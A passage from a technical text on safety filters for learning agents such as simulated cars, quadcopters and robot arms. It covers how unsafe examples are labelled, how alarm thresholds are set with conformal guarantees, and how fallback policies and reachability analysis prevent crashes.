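In the maze, each row of G and b describes a straight line with the permitted moves on one side, and the network produced two such lines. Training penalises a positive example by its largest violation, because a good move must respect every limit. It penalises a negative example by the smallest margin by which it satisfies any limit, since breaking one is enough to make a move bad. If the agent proposes a forbidden move, the program executes the nearest permitted one. With these limits, the agent started and finished with a higher reward than an unrestricted agent.

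### Disagreement with a reference driver

A program can also derive labels by comparing a learner with a good driver. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this in TORCS, an open racing simulator. Their reference driver was a hand-written program that knew the car's exact position, heading and speed and its distance from other cars. A network learned to imitate it from camera images, predicting a steering angle between −1 and 1 and whether to brake. A smaller network, the "safety policy", used the driving network's internal features to predict whether its steering would be far from the reference driver's. An image counted as unsafe if

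(network's steering − reference driver's steering)² > 0.0025.

This corresponds to a difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full steering range. Zhang and Cho chose the value so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe, and 77.70% counted as safe. The threshold therefore reflects the usual size of the network's errors rather than how large an error the car could make without crashing.

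Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, improves on DAgger, which needs the right action from the reference driver for every frame. The network drives until the safety policy predicts a large error, and then the reference driver takes over. SafeDAgger adds only the frames that trigger this prediction to the training set, labelled with the reference driver's actions. Zhang and Cho then retrained the driving network and the safety policy and repeated the process, adding 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 frames in three rounds. For comparison, they ran DAgger with up to 390,000 frames per round and trained on random samples of the same sizes as SafeDAgger's.

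The training data came from seven tracks, with 40 other cars for traffic, and testing took place on three other tracks. Even before the first round, the network drove perfectly on the test tracks if the safety policy could call on the reference driver, which controlled the car 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. After the third round, the network drove perfectly on its own, and it improved much faster than with DAgger. These results probably overstate what a module that relies only on a camera could do, because the reference driver had exact measurements.

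The label measures disagreement with the reference driver, which is not always dangerous. Two good drivers can take a bend on slightly different lines, and the label would count the difference as unsafe. The label also ignores braking, so if the reference driver steers straight and brakes behind a slower car, a network that steers straight and doesn't brake is still labelled "safe". The label does seem to follow difficulty to some extent, since the safety policy appeared to react to other cars and sharp bends in the sample frames that Zhang and Cho examined.

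The label has two more drawbacks for reinforcement learning. It depends on the network being supervised, so the same image can change from unsafe to safe as the driving improves, and the program has to recompute the labels each time. Also, an agent that learns to drive better than its instructor will disagree with the instructor where it has improved.

### How early a frame becomes unsafe

A network that recognises only the moment of impact can't take over in time, so the unsafe label has to begin earlier. Existing crash datasets often don't mark this earlier point. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) compares ten sets of dashcam videos. Two of them give the exact accident frame, but neither marks when the hazard first becomes recognisable.

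People can identify that moment. For *BADAS* (2025), a study of collision prediction, ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would start to act in 726 collisions. The median was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the times fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. At the steering car's 50 km/h, the median corresponds to about 24 metres, or the last 17 frames at ten frames a second. *BADAS* treats alerts more than 3.47 seconds before impact as probable reactions to normal variation in traffic. Labels that start too early similarly train the network to raise false alarms during ordinary driving.

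How late the label can start depends on the fallback policy. Suppose the policy needs one second to steer clear and its command takes another 0.07 seconds to have an effect. If the labels begin 0.7 seconds before impact, the network learns to raise the alarm too late to prevent the crash. Starting them 1.7 seconds before impact leaves about 0.6 seconds to spare.

Pham and colleagues based their labels on whether recovery is still possible. In a harder version of their task, the dot has momentum and can't stop immediately. An action is negative if failure within a set number of steps is inevitable after it, for instance if the dot keeps accelerating when it no longer has room to brake. After a crash, only the final action is certain to have been negative. Actions followed by enough safe steps are positive, and those in between are uncertain.

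To resolve the uncertain cases, the program trains a recovery policy solely to survive and starts it from those situations. If the policy survives, the program labels the action that led there, and all earlier ones, as positive. If it has not survived after a set number of attempts, the program labels that action and all later ones as negative. This requires no instructor, but someone must be able to put the machine back into a chosen state and let it crash repeatedly. The labels also depend on the skill of the recovery policy, because a poor one will lead the program to label actions as negative even when recovery was possible.

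Pham and colleagues labelled actions. A network trained on such labels can veto as late as the last recoverable moment, because blocking the action leaves the machine in a state from which it can still escape. A network that classifies only states reacts after the action, so its unsafe labels must begin while recovery is still possible.

Live labels tend to come late because people need time to react. The frames just before a block, stop or takeover then count as safe even though they show the problem developing. In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, a method that learned only to avoid stops did worse when each stop came a fixed number of steps late, while a method that also drew on an existing policy still performed well.

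Several methods can correct for the delay. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) puts the steps before each takeover in a separate class and treats them as lower quality. Zhang and Cho trained one version of their safety policy to predict disagreement a second ahead and saw a similar trend in the results. A builder who keeps the full recording, with the time of every intervention, can later try several starting points for the labels and compare them.

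### Finding enough rare dangers

Most of an instructor's time goes on watching nothing happen. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total labelling time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the number of seconds per label, ρ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and N is the number of dangerous examples the network needs. For the game Pong they had t = 0.8, ρ = 166 and N = 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

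The value of ρ was low because the agent was a beginner and kept trying the forbidden action. Once it had learned to avoid that action, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples for this one very simple danger would then take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 111 days of non-stop labelling, or 333 working days of eight hours each.

Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues estimate is the human limit, labelling would take two weeks of non-stop work. Reducing ρ can save far more time than labelling faster. If an instructor stages danger in half of all frames, ρ is 2, and collecting 120 dangerous examples takes just over three minutes at 0.8 seconds per frame. However, 120 frames staged in quick succession vary much less than 120 separate mistakes by an agent.

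It therefore makes sense to collect labels early, while the agent is still clumsy. Saunders and colleagues also suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or that learn in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. Another suggestion is to call the instructor only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the program that makes the call must then never miss a new danger.

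A simulator can also provide the labels. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a teacher program with access to information hidden from the camera corrected a simulated robot's actions, and a network learned to reproduce the corrections from images. The researchers also altered the recorded actions and had the teacher label them again, which gave more examples from the same images. Corrections were still rare, so the network could have scored well by leaving nearly every action uncorrected. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it to recognise whether a person was in view.

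The number of examples needed varies widely between tasks. Yang and colleagues started with 1,024 safe and 1,024 near-dangerous states for a simulated car that had to dodge other cars, and SECURE still worked with 1% of them, about ten of each kind. In the block-pushing task, performance fell when they kept 10% of the data. SECURE also became too permissive when safe states outnumbered near-dangerous ones by more than two to one in the car task or four to one in the block task.

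### Inconsistent labels

People disagree about when a situation becomes dangerous. For the *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025), ten annotators marked the earliest moment at which a driver should intervene. Because their answers were so subjective, the organisers used the second-latest of the ten times instead of the median, to shorten the warning period and make the labels more consistent. But later labels also leave a fallback policy less time to act before the crash.

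Takeovers vary in quality as well as timing. In the *Q-OIL* study, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference estimate of each action's value. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, also treats takeover data as a mixture of good and bad corrections. A builder may therefore have good reason to train a safety network on the timing of takeovers, but not to train a fallback policy on the human's commands.

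Checking the labels can be worth the effort. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the labels on their network's 20,000 training frames after an early version failed in the game Road Runner. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Yang and colleagues are less concerned about wrong labels. They deliberately flipped labels and report that SECURE performed strongly with up to 50% of them wrong. This is hard to accept as it stands, because flipping a random half of the labels in a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples leaves no information about which is which. The test must have differed from a simple random flip.

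Randomly flipping labels is a mild test, because scattered errors partly cancel out among similar examples. An instructor who always reacts half a second late makes the same error every time, and more data from that instructor won't correct it. A written rule like the one Yin and colleagues gave their operator can reduce differences in judgement. Having a second person label part of the same recording would show how much disagreement remains.

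## Training the safety network and choosing its threshold

After training the safety network on the labelled examples, the builder should set its threshold using recordings the network has never seen. Networks usually do better on their training images than on new ones, so a threshold that catches 99% of the dangers in the training set will probably catch fewer in use.

### Dividing the recordings

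All frames from a run should go into the same set. Otherwise the test set contains near-duplicates of training frames, and the test partly measures memorisation. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured this effect on a different task, separating the colours of surfaces in an animated film from the light falling on them. Splitting the film by frame instead of by scene raised the test score by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, equivalent to cutting the squared error by about a third. With longer training the gap exceeded 10 decibels, a more than tenfold difference in squared error.

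Splitting by run may not be enough, because two laps of the same track also look alike. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, and one of them, a data scientist, said that even very similar images in the two sets count as leakage. Driving datasets often contain repeated routes, and one remedy is to split them by route. If the steering car's module has to work on new tracks, this would mean keeping one of the three tracks out of training.

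Two sets are also too few if the builder compares several versions of the network, chooses a threshold and then wants a fair final test. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained safety filters for a simulated ball in a maze. They used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing versions and settings, 600 for choosing the threshold and 400 for the final test. They generated the threshold and test episodes only after fixing all models and settings.

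### Showing the network motion

The input also has to show motion. Hilleli and El-Yaniv used two screenshots taken half a second apart, during which the car travels about seven metres, enough for a drift to become visible. Mootz and colleagues gave their networks the current image, the previous one and the difference between the two, so that anything that had moved stood out.

A network can also predict the near future and classify the prediction as safe or unsafe. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, tried this on simulated test flights, where a pilot should abort a manoeuvre before the sideways acceleration reaches half the force of gravity. Their monitor used a linear formula to predict the instrument readings 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart. Classifying the prediction gave fewer false alarms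 than classifying the recent readings directly. The monitor only had to predict a few instrument values, which is much easier than predicting images.

### Loss functions and rare examples

Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained their safety network with squared error on labels of +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. Suppose a fraction p of all frames that look like s are unsafe. The average loss on these frames is

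p(−1 − S(s))² + (1 − p)(1 − S(s))²

and it is smallest when S(s) = 1 − 2p. A well-trained network would therefore give a score of 0.8 to frames with a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a score of 0 to frames with a 50% chance.

The usual alternative is cross-entropy. The network outputs a probability q that the frame is unsafe, and the loss is −log q for an unsafe frame and −log(1 − q) for a safe one. The average loss is smallest when q = p, so in the ideal case both losses lead to the same information. However, cross-entropy keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a mistake, while squared error levels off near its maximum of 4. If the network gives an unsafe frame a 1% chance of being unsafe, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the squared error for the corresponding score is 3.92. At 0.01%, the cross-entropy is 9.2 and the squared error is almost exactly 4.

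The tanh function at the end of Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network makes this worse because it is almost flat near −1 and 1, so a confidently wrong output hardly moves when the weights change. For an unsafe frame with a score of 0.98, the correction is less than a tenth as strong as with cross-entropy, and these are the most important mistakes to fix. Using cross-entropy or leaving out the tanh during training avoids the problem.

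Squared error itself performs well. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020), it matched or beat cross-entropy in accuracy on 22 of 28 tasks. In the experiments in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021), the two losses gave similar accuracy on new data, and squared error gave probabilities closer to the actual frequencies.

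Rare unsafe examples have little influence on either loss, because the safe ones dominate the average. A common remedy is to multiply the loss on each unsafe example by a weight w. If 2% of the frames are unsafe, w = 49 gives the two groups equal influence. It also changes what the output means. A network trained with cross-entropy now tends towards

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

instead of p. With w = 49, a frame with a 2% chance of being unsafe gets an output of 50%, and one with a 10% chance gets 84%. Staged danger has a similar effect without any weights. If half the training frames are unsafe but only 2% are in use, the network overestimates the danger by the same formula. The builder therefore has to choose the threshold after weighting, and on data with a realistic share of unsafe frames if the false alarms are to be counted correctly.

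### Why accuracy misleads

The accident table for the steering car covers 1.8 million frames. Suppose 2% of them, or 36,000, are unsafe. The table below compares two invented thresholds with a network that never raises an alarm.

| | Unsafe frames missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: misses 1%, 5% false alarms | 360 | 88,200 | 29% | 95.1% |
| Looser: misses 5%, 1% false alarms | 1,800 | 17,640 | 66% | 98.9% |
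| No alarms | 36,000 | 0 | – | 98.0% |

The strict threshold has the lowest accuracy of the three, although it catches 99% of the unsafe frames. Most of its alarms are false only because safe frames are so common. It flags 5% of the 1,764,000 safe frames, which gives 88,200 false alarms, and 99% of the 36,000 unsafe frames, which gives 35,640 correct ones.

The strict threshold catches 1,440 more unsafe frames than the looser one but raises 70,560 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra unsafe frame caught. It is the better choice if missing an unsafe frame is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The extra false alarms take control from the agent for about two of the 50 hours of driving, which seems acceptable if the alternative is a damaged car. The lost time would matter more if the false alarms all fell on one difficult bend, because the agent would then get little practice there.

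If the scores are reliable, the threshold can be calculated from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. When a miss is c times as bad, raising an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + c) minimizes the expected harm. For c = 99, this means raising an alarm when the probability exceeds 1%, or when the score is below 0.98 on Hilleli and El-Yaniv's scale. However, scores near the ends of the scale are often unreliable, so the builder should still count the errors on held-out runs.

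Counts of frames can mislead too, because neighbouring frames are not independent. If each danger lasts two seconds, the 36,000 unsafe frames make up 1,800 dangers. The 360 missed frames could be the first frames of 360 different dangers, each caught a tenth of a second late, or all the frames of 18 dangers that the network missed completely. A car would probably survive most of the late alarms, but not 18 complete misses. The number of dangers the network caught in time is therefore a better measure.

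The same dependence between frames makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a network catches every frame in a test with 50 dangers, each lasting 20 frames. If all 1,000 frames were independent, we could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.3%. If only the 50 dangers are independent, we can be 95% confident only that it is below about 6%.

### Setting the threshold from stopped runs

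*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to choose a threshold that limits missed dangers, even with very few examples. A person watches a robot carry out its task, usually in simulation, and stops every run that becomes unsafe. From each stopped run, the program keeps only the state at the moment of the stop. It also keeps states from the runs that nobody stopped.

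A new state x gets the score

s(x) = (squared distance to the nearest stopping point) − (squared distance to the nearest safe state).

A low score means that x looks more like the states where the person intervened, and the program raises an alarm if s(x) ≤ r. To find the threshold r, the program scores each stopping point as if it were new, comparing it with the other stopping points and the safe states. It then sorts these N scores. For an allowed miss rate ε, r is the k-th smallest, where

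k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

This is conformal prediction, a rank-based statistical method that needs no assumption about the scores' distribution. If the next dangerous state arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest recorded score is therefore at least k/(N + 1). Feldman and colleagues proved that this still holds when the program uses the same stopping points to compute the score and set the threshold.

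With N = 25 and an allowed miss rate of 20%, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 20.8, so r is the 21st smallest score. The chance of missing a new danger is then at most 5/26, or 19.2%. Setting r to the largest of the 25 scores gives the strictest guarantee, but a new score still has up to a 1 in 26 chance of being larger, so 25 examples can't guarantee a miss rate below 3.8%. A guarantee of 0.1% requires 999 examples. Collecting them takes about 4,440 runs if the person stops 45 runs in every 200, or about 100,000 if the robot fails only once in 100 runs.

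The guarantee applies to whole runs, since a run with no alarm also has none at the stopping point. But the alarm may not come until the person would have stopped the robot, so late stops have to be corrected here too, for instance by keeping the state from a few steps earlier.

The 20% is also an average over all the sets of 25 examples the builder could have collected, and the miss rate for a particular set can be higher. When the threshold comes from separate held-out examples, the true miss rate in this case has a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, so a rate of 27% would not be unusual. Even with 999 held-out examples, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 examples.

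A neural safety network can use the same rule, provided the examples used to set the threshold were not used in training. The builder scores one unsafe frame from each held-out run and, if lower scores mean more danger, sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score. Using several frames from the same run would invalidate the argument about ranks, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

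The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A network that can't tell safe from unsafe can still meet any allowed miss rate by raising an alarm almost everywhere. Setting the threshold on successful runs limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set the threshold at the highest danger score from 19 successful runs, which limits the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run to 5%. To guarantee detection, a builder needs failed runs as well, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes.

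### Results with quadcopters

In the first test by Feldman and colleagues, a simulated quadcopter flew toward a target using a planner that did not know about the obstacles in the room, and it crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and an allowed miss rate of 20%, the warning system let through no collisions in 50 test flights, while the guarantee allowed about five. They repeated the procedure 20 times with new data and 500 test flights, and the average rate of crashes without an alarm stayed within the guarantee at every level they tried.

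Using both safe and unsafe examples gave fewer false alarms than using only one kind. Safe examples alone did poorly because many harmless flights began far from any recorded one. The nearest-neighbour score also did better than a neural network and a support vector machine trained on the same data. Only a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, did about as well, and only with extra weight on the unsafe examples. These three methods needed 10 of the 25 crashes set aside to choose the threshold, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or 9%. With thousands of examples, a neural network might well do better than the nearest-neighbour score.

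This quadcopter's state consisted of nine numbers for position, orientation and velocity. In a second test, a neural network tried to fly the quadcopter through a gate in a realistic simulator, and the warning system had only camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Each image was 50 × 50 pixels in colour, or 7,500 numbers, which the warning system compressed to 400 before measuring distances.

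Feldman and colleagues fitted the system to 30 stopped and 100 safe flights and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. The average miss rate again stayed within the allowed level. Compressing the data with principal component analysis, a simple statistical method, gave fewer false alarms than using a neural network trained for the purpose or a pretrained vision model. Averaging over 20 splits makes the miss rate look more certain than it is, because each test included only 15 stopped flights and every split drew on the same 45. The flights also took place in one room with one gate, and a single person decided what counted as unsafe.

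### Why the guarantee lapses as the agent learns

The argument about ranks holds only if new dangers arise in the same way as the recorded ones, which requires a fixed policy. Feldman and colleagues broke this assumption by changing the quadcopter's planner to avoid the region the warning system flagged as unsafe. The collision rate fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining crashes were concentrated at the corners of obstacles. The planner now avoided the dangers the system detected, so most of those left were ones the system missed.

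They got a better result by leaving the planner unchanged until an alarm, then switching to a controller that steered towards recorded safe flights. Collisions fell to 14%. The threshold remained valid because, up to the alarm, the quadcopter behaved exactly as it had when they collected the data. In a further test, one of the researchers flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe, and they then flew a real quadcopter 30 times with this arrangement. It avoided some of the earlier unsafe behaviour, such as flying through a ladder, but they give no failure rate for these flights.

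A reinforcement learning agent changes its policy continually, and with it the mix of dangers it encounters. Feldman and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Let d be the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of dangerous states. The miss rate can then rise by up to

(2d − d²) · N/(N + 1).

With N = 25 and d = 0.1, an allowed miss rate of 20% rises to 38%. The increase is often smaller in practice. In one simulation, obstacles stood on both sides of a room, and Feldman and colleagues varied how often the quadcopter started on each side. When a quarter of the starts during data collection were on one side, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5% no matter how often the quadcopter later started there, but it rose sharply when the data included no starts on that side. Having examples of every kind of danger may therefore matter more for a learning agent than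 getting their proportions right.

One remedy is to recalibrate after each policy change. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, did this for a simulated car near a pedestrian who reacts to how the car drives. They collected new data under each policy and added a margin for how much the next policy could change the pedestrian's path. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin. Both methods need a limit on how strongly a policy change affects the outcome, which would be hard to obtain for a car that learns from screenshots.

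Another method, described in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), uses data from a policy with acceptable risk to determine how far a new policy may depart from it. This requires knowing how likely each policy is to choose each action. Thresholds can also be adjusted continuously during use, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that the guarantee for at least one such method covers only the long-run average. Many misses just after a policy change could then be offset by few misses later, but a single miss could destroy the machine.

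For the steering car, the simplest option would be to pause learning periodically, collect new unsafe runs with the current agent and set the threshold again. This takes longer as the agent improves and dangers become rarer.

### Safe states the network cannot tell apart from unsafe ones

A threshold can separate safe scenes from unsafe ones only if the network preserves the differences between them. Most image networks first compress the picture into a short list of numbers, called a latent or learned representation. If a safe and an unsafe scene produce nearly the same numbers, a safety network that uses them has to treat both scenes alike, so a threshold strict enough to block the unsafe scene also blocks the safe one.

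Mootz and colleagues devised a way to measure this. They divide the recorded cases into cells, each with similar representations and actions. The overlap is the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe case. Suppose there are two cells, one with 90 safe and 10 unsafe cases and the other with 110 safe cases. The overlap is 90 out of 200, or 45%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block the whole first cell to block the 10 unsafe cases, so it also blocks at least 45% of the safe cases.

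Mootz and colleagues tested safety filters on a planner that steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The filter checked each action and braked if it classified the action as unsafe. They compared three representations: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model trained partly on safety labels, and one from a separate network trained only on safety. They set each filter's threshold for a 2% miss rate, using one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes, and all three filters came close to that rate.

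| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate safety network reduced the collision rate to about 7% without lowering the share of goals reached. The filters on the two world models allowed even fewer wall contacts, largely because they kept stopping the ball.

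A single overall miss rate can hide frequent misses of a less common danger. The first filter met its 2% target while missing 15% of the dangers caused by the block, because most dangers came from the walls. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause of these misses with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter never distinguished the two scenes, although the block was clearly visible in its images. The separate safety network's filter distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

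Training a safety network on frozen features from a driving network carries a similar risk, since those features may leave out hazards that didn't matter for steering. An easy way to check is to test the safety network on pairs of images that differ only in the hazard. It also makes sense to calculate the miss rate separately for each kind of danger and, if there are enough examples, to set the threshold by the kind with the highest miss rate.

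With a stricter threshold, a poor representation causes a filter to block more safe actions. At an allowed miss rate of 20%, all three filters blocked about 4% of safe actions. At 0.2%, the filter on the ordinary world model blocked 67% and the one on the separate safety network blocked 28%.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate safety network. It is therefore useful for comparing representations but not as an absolute measure. The trained filters also refused fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they could distinguish cases within a cell. The comparison comes from a single maze, and each world model was trained once. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the actions a planner chooses.

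## Choosing the policy that takes over, and when to switch

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback policy can still avert it. Suppose a car is heading straight for a barrier at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It covers about 1 metre in the 70 milliseconds before a command takes effect. If the fallback policy then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels another 13.9²/(2 × 7), or about 14 metres, before it stops. The alarm must therefore come roughly 15 metres before the barrier. Hilleli and El-Yaniv labelled frames unsafe when the car was on the edge of the road or beyond it, so a network that learned these labels perfectly would raise the alarm at the edge. If the barrier stands 3 metres past the edge, that is about 12 metres too late.

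Steering away takes less room than braking if the car leaves the road at a shallow angle. With the same 7 m/s² of grip sideways, the car can turn in a circle with a radius of about 28 metres. If it crosses the edge at 10 degrees, it drifts out another 0.6 metres, including what it covers during the delay, before it runs parallel to the road. At 30 degrees it drifts 4.2 metres, and above about 53 degrees braking takes less room. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's fallback policy could only steer. It could probably rescue a car that left the road at a shallow angle, which may be why the module prevented so many accidents with such late labels.

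Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback policy as well as the situation. Mootz and colleagues used braking as the fallback and labelled an action unsafe if the ball touched anything during the action or the braking that followed. A filter trained on these labels learns to predict whether braking will still work after the action.

Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state and the filter allows only actions that lead to another recoverable state. When the filter blocks an action, the fallback policy takes over, and by definition it can keep the machine safe from any recoverable state. The machine therefore stays in recoverable states unless the filter misses a danger or the fallback policy behaves differently from the one the labels were based on. Anyone who replaces the fallback policy must check the labels again.

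### Options for the fallback policy

An imitation policy is the easiest choice, because a builder who has recorded demonstrations already has one. But the demonstrations may not include the states in which the policy has to take over. One remedy is for the instructor to demonstrate recoveries by driving to the edge of the road and steering back. The builder then trains the policy only on the steering back, because including the drive to the edge would teach it to leave the road.

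Stopping and handing over control, as Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest for physical machines, works if the machine has room to stop and can do so safely. It fails if a car stops in front of fast traffic, or if a two-legged robot is already off balance. Stopping can also prevent the machine from finishing its task. In the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, the ball neither reached its goal nor collided in 22% of the episodes with a reachable goal, even with a filter that knew the block's exact position.

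A fixed substitute action is simpler still. It suits a machine with one action that is harmless almost everywhere, such as a slow robot arm that can hold its position, although holding position fails if the danger is already in motion, such as a glass tipping over. The steering car has no such action. Steering left helps at the right-hand edge of the road but makes things worse at the left-hand edge, and taking no action runs the car off the road at the next bend.

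A learned recovery policy is trained to avoid failure, regardless of the task. It can discover manoeuvres that no instructor demonstrated, but it needs an environment in which it can fail during training, such as a simulator or a world model. It will also perform poorly on any manoeuvre missing from its training experience.

Gradual blending avoids an abrupt switch. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, combined an existing supervisor policy with the learner:

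executed action = k · (supervisor's action) + (1 − k) · (learner's action)

The weight k starts near 1 and shrinks as the learner improves. Each reduction changes the executed action wherever the two policies disagree. Suppose the supervisor proposes a steering value of 0.4 and the learner −0.4. At k = 0.5 the car goes straight, but at k = 0.4 it steers at −0.08. To avoid such jumps, Zhang, Balkcom and Li trained a "pioneer" network to keep the combined action nearly the same at the next weight, and it replaces the learner when k drops. In this example, the pioneer would have to propose about −0.27.

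They tested this mainly on a simulated lunar lander. Without the pioneer network, performance fell sharply once k dropped below 0.47, but it stayed much steadier when the network was included. Blending also helped when the supervisor was poor. In 300 attempts, the supervisor crashed 54 times on its own, while the blend of supervisor and learner crashed 23 times. On a pendulum-balancing task, however, blending with a poor supervisor was only slightly better than using the supervisor alone. All the policies received measurements of the machine's state rather than images.

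The average of two safe actions can be dangerous. If the supervisor wants to pass a tree on one side and the learner on the other, equal weights steer the car into the tree. The weight k also depends on the stage of training, not on the danger, so late in training the supervisor has little influence even just before a crash. The fallback controller could instead get more weight as the machine approaches the safety boundary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the two controllers can still cancel each other out and that such a blend is hard to prove safe. For the steering car, blending wouldn't work at all without a different control, because there is nothing useful between pressing the left key and pressing the right one.

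### When failure becomes unavoidable

Reachability analysis calculates which states still allow an escape. It starts with a function h(s) that describes only the present, positive if the state is safe and negative if the machine has already failed. (This is the opposite sign from the h in the penalty formula earlier.) Let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s. The safety value V then satisfies

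V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The maximum selects the action that leads to the highest future value, and the minimum keeps the lowest value of h along the way. V(s) is therefore the lowest h that the machine will reach if it takes the best available actions from now on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a system with a negative V as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts".

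In this example, a car has four possible states and two actions. Its distance from the barrier in metres is h, which is set to −1 if the car has hit the barrier.

| State | h | After steering back | After going straight | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: middle of the road | 3 | A | B | 3 |
| B: edge of the road | 1 | A | C | 1 |
| C: sliding on the grass | 0.5 | D | D | −1 |
| D: against the barrier | −1 | D | D | −1 |

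We find V by setting it equal to h everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. In state C, both actions lead to D, so V(C) = min{0.5, −1} = −1. In state B, steering back leads to A, so V(B) = min{1, max(3, −1)} = 1. State A keeps its value of 3, and a second round changes nothing.

A classifier that detects present failure would flag only D, but V is also negative in C, although the car hasn't touched anything yet. The calculation also provides a fallback policy, which is to choose the action that leads to the highest V (in B, steering back).

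The maximum assumes that the fallback policy always takes the best action. Suppose instead that the fallback is an imitation policy whose training demonstrations never included the edge of the road, and that it drives straight ahead in B. If we replace the maximum with the value of the action this policy takes, V(B) becomes min{1, −1} = −1. This policy can no longer save the car once it reaches B, one state earlier than before, although a better fallback policy still could.

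In this example, a module that evaluates actions can let the agent drive in B and veto only the action that leads to C. A module that evaluates only states has to take over in B whichever action the agent chooses, so its threshold must be above 1, for instance 2.

### Learning the fallback policy from images

With camera images, there is no table of states and no formula for f. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced both with a world model that works on a compressed representation z of the images. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to recognise them. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces both V and the fallback policy, using

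V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

Here z′ is the predicted next z, E averages over the possible predictions, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The discount ensures a unique solution, which the original formula lacks. In the four-state example, V(A) = V(B) = 0 would also satisfy the original formula. The fallback policy trains on predictions, so the robot doesn't have to fail repeatedly while the policy learns.

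In use, the module vetoes a proposed action if the predicted next state's V is at or below a threshold ε. In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy set it to 0.4 in one experiment and 0.3 in another, noting that a positive value allows for numerical errors and delays.

This largely solves the problem of how early an unsafe label should begin. The instructor only has to mark failures that are visible in the image, and training determines how much warning the fallback policy needs. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's labels might work well for this. If being off the road counts as the failure, V should turn negative while the car is still on the road but can no longer stay there.

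In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts per method, the module reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%, which is still far from reliable. The task policy's own training had already included a penalty for toppling blocks, but this again had not been enough.

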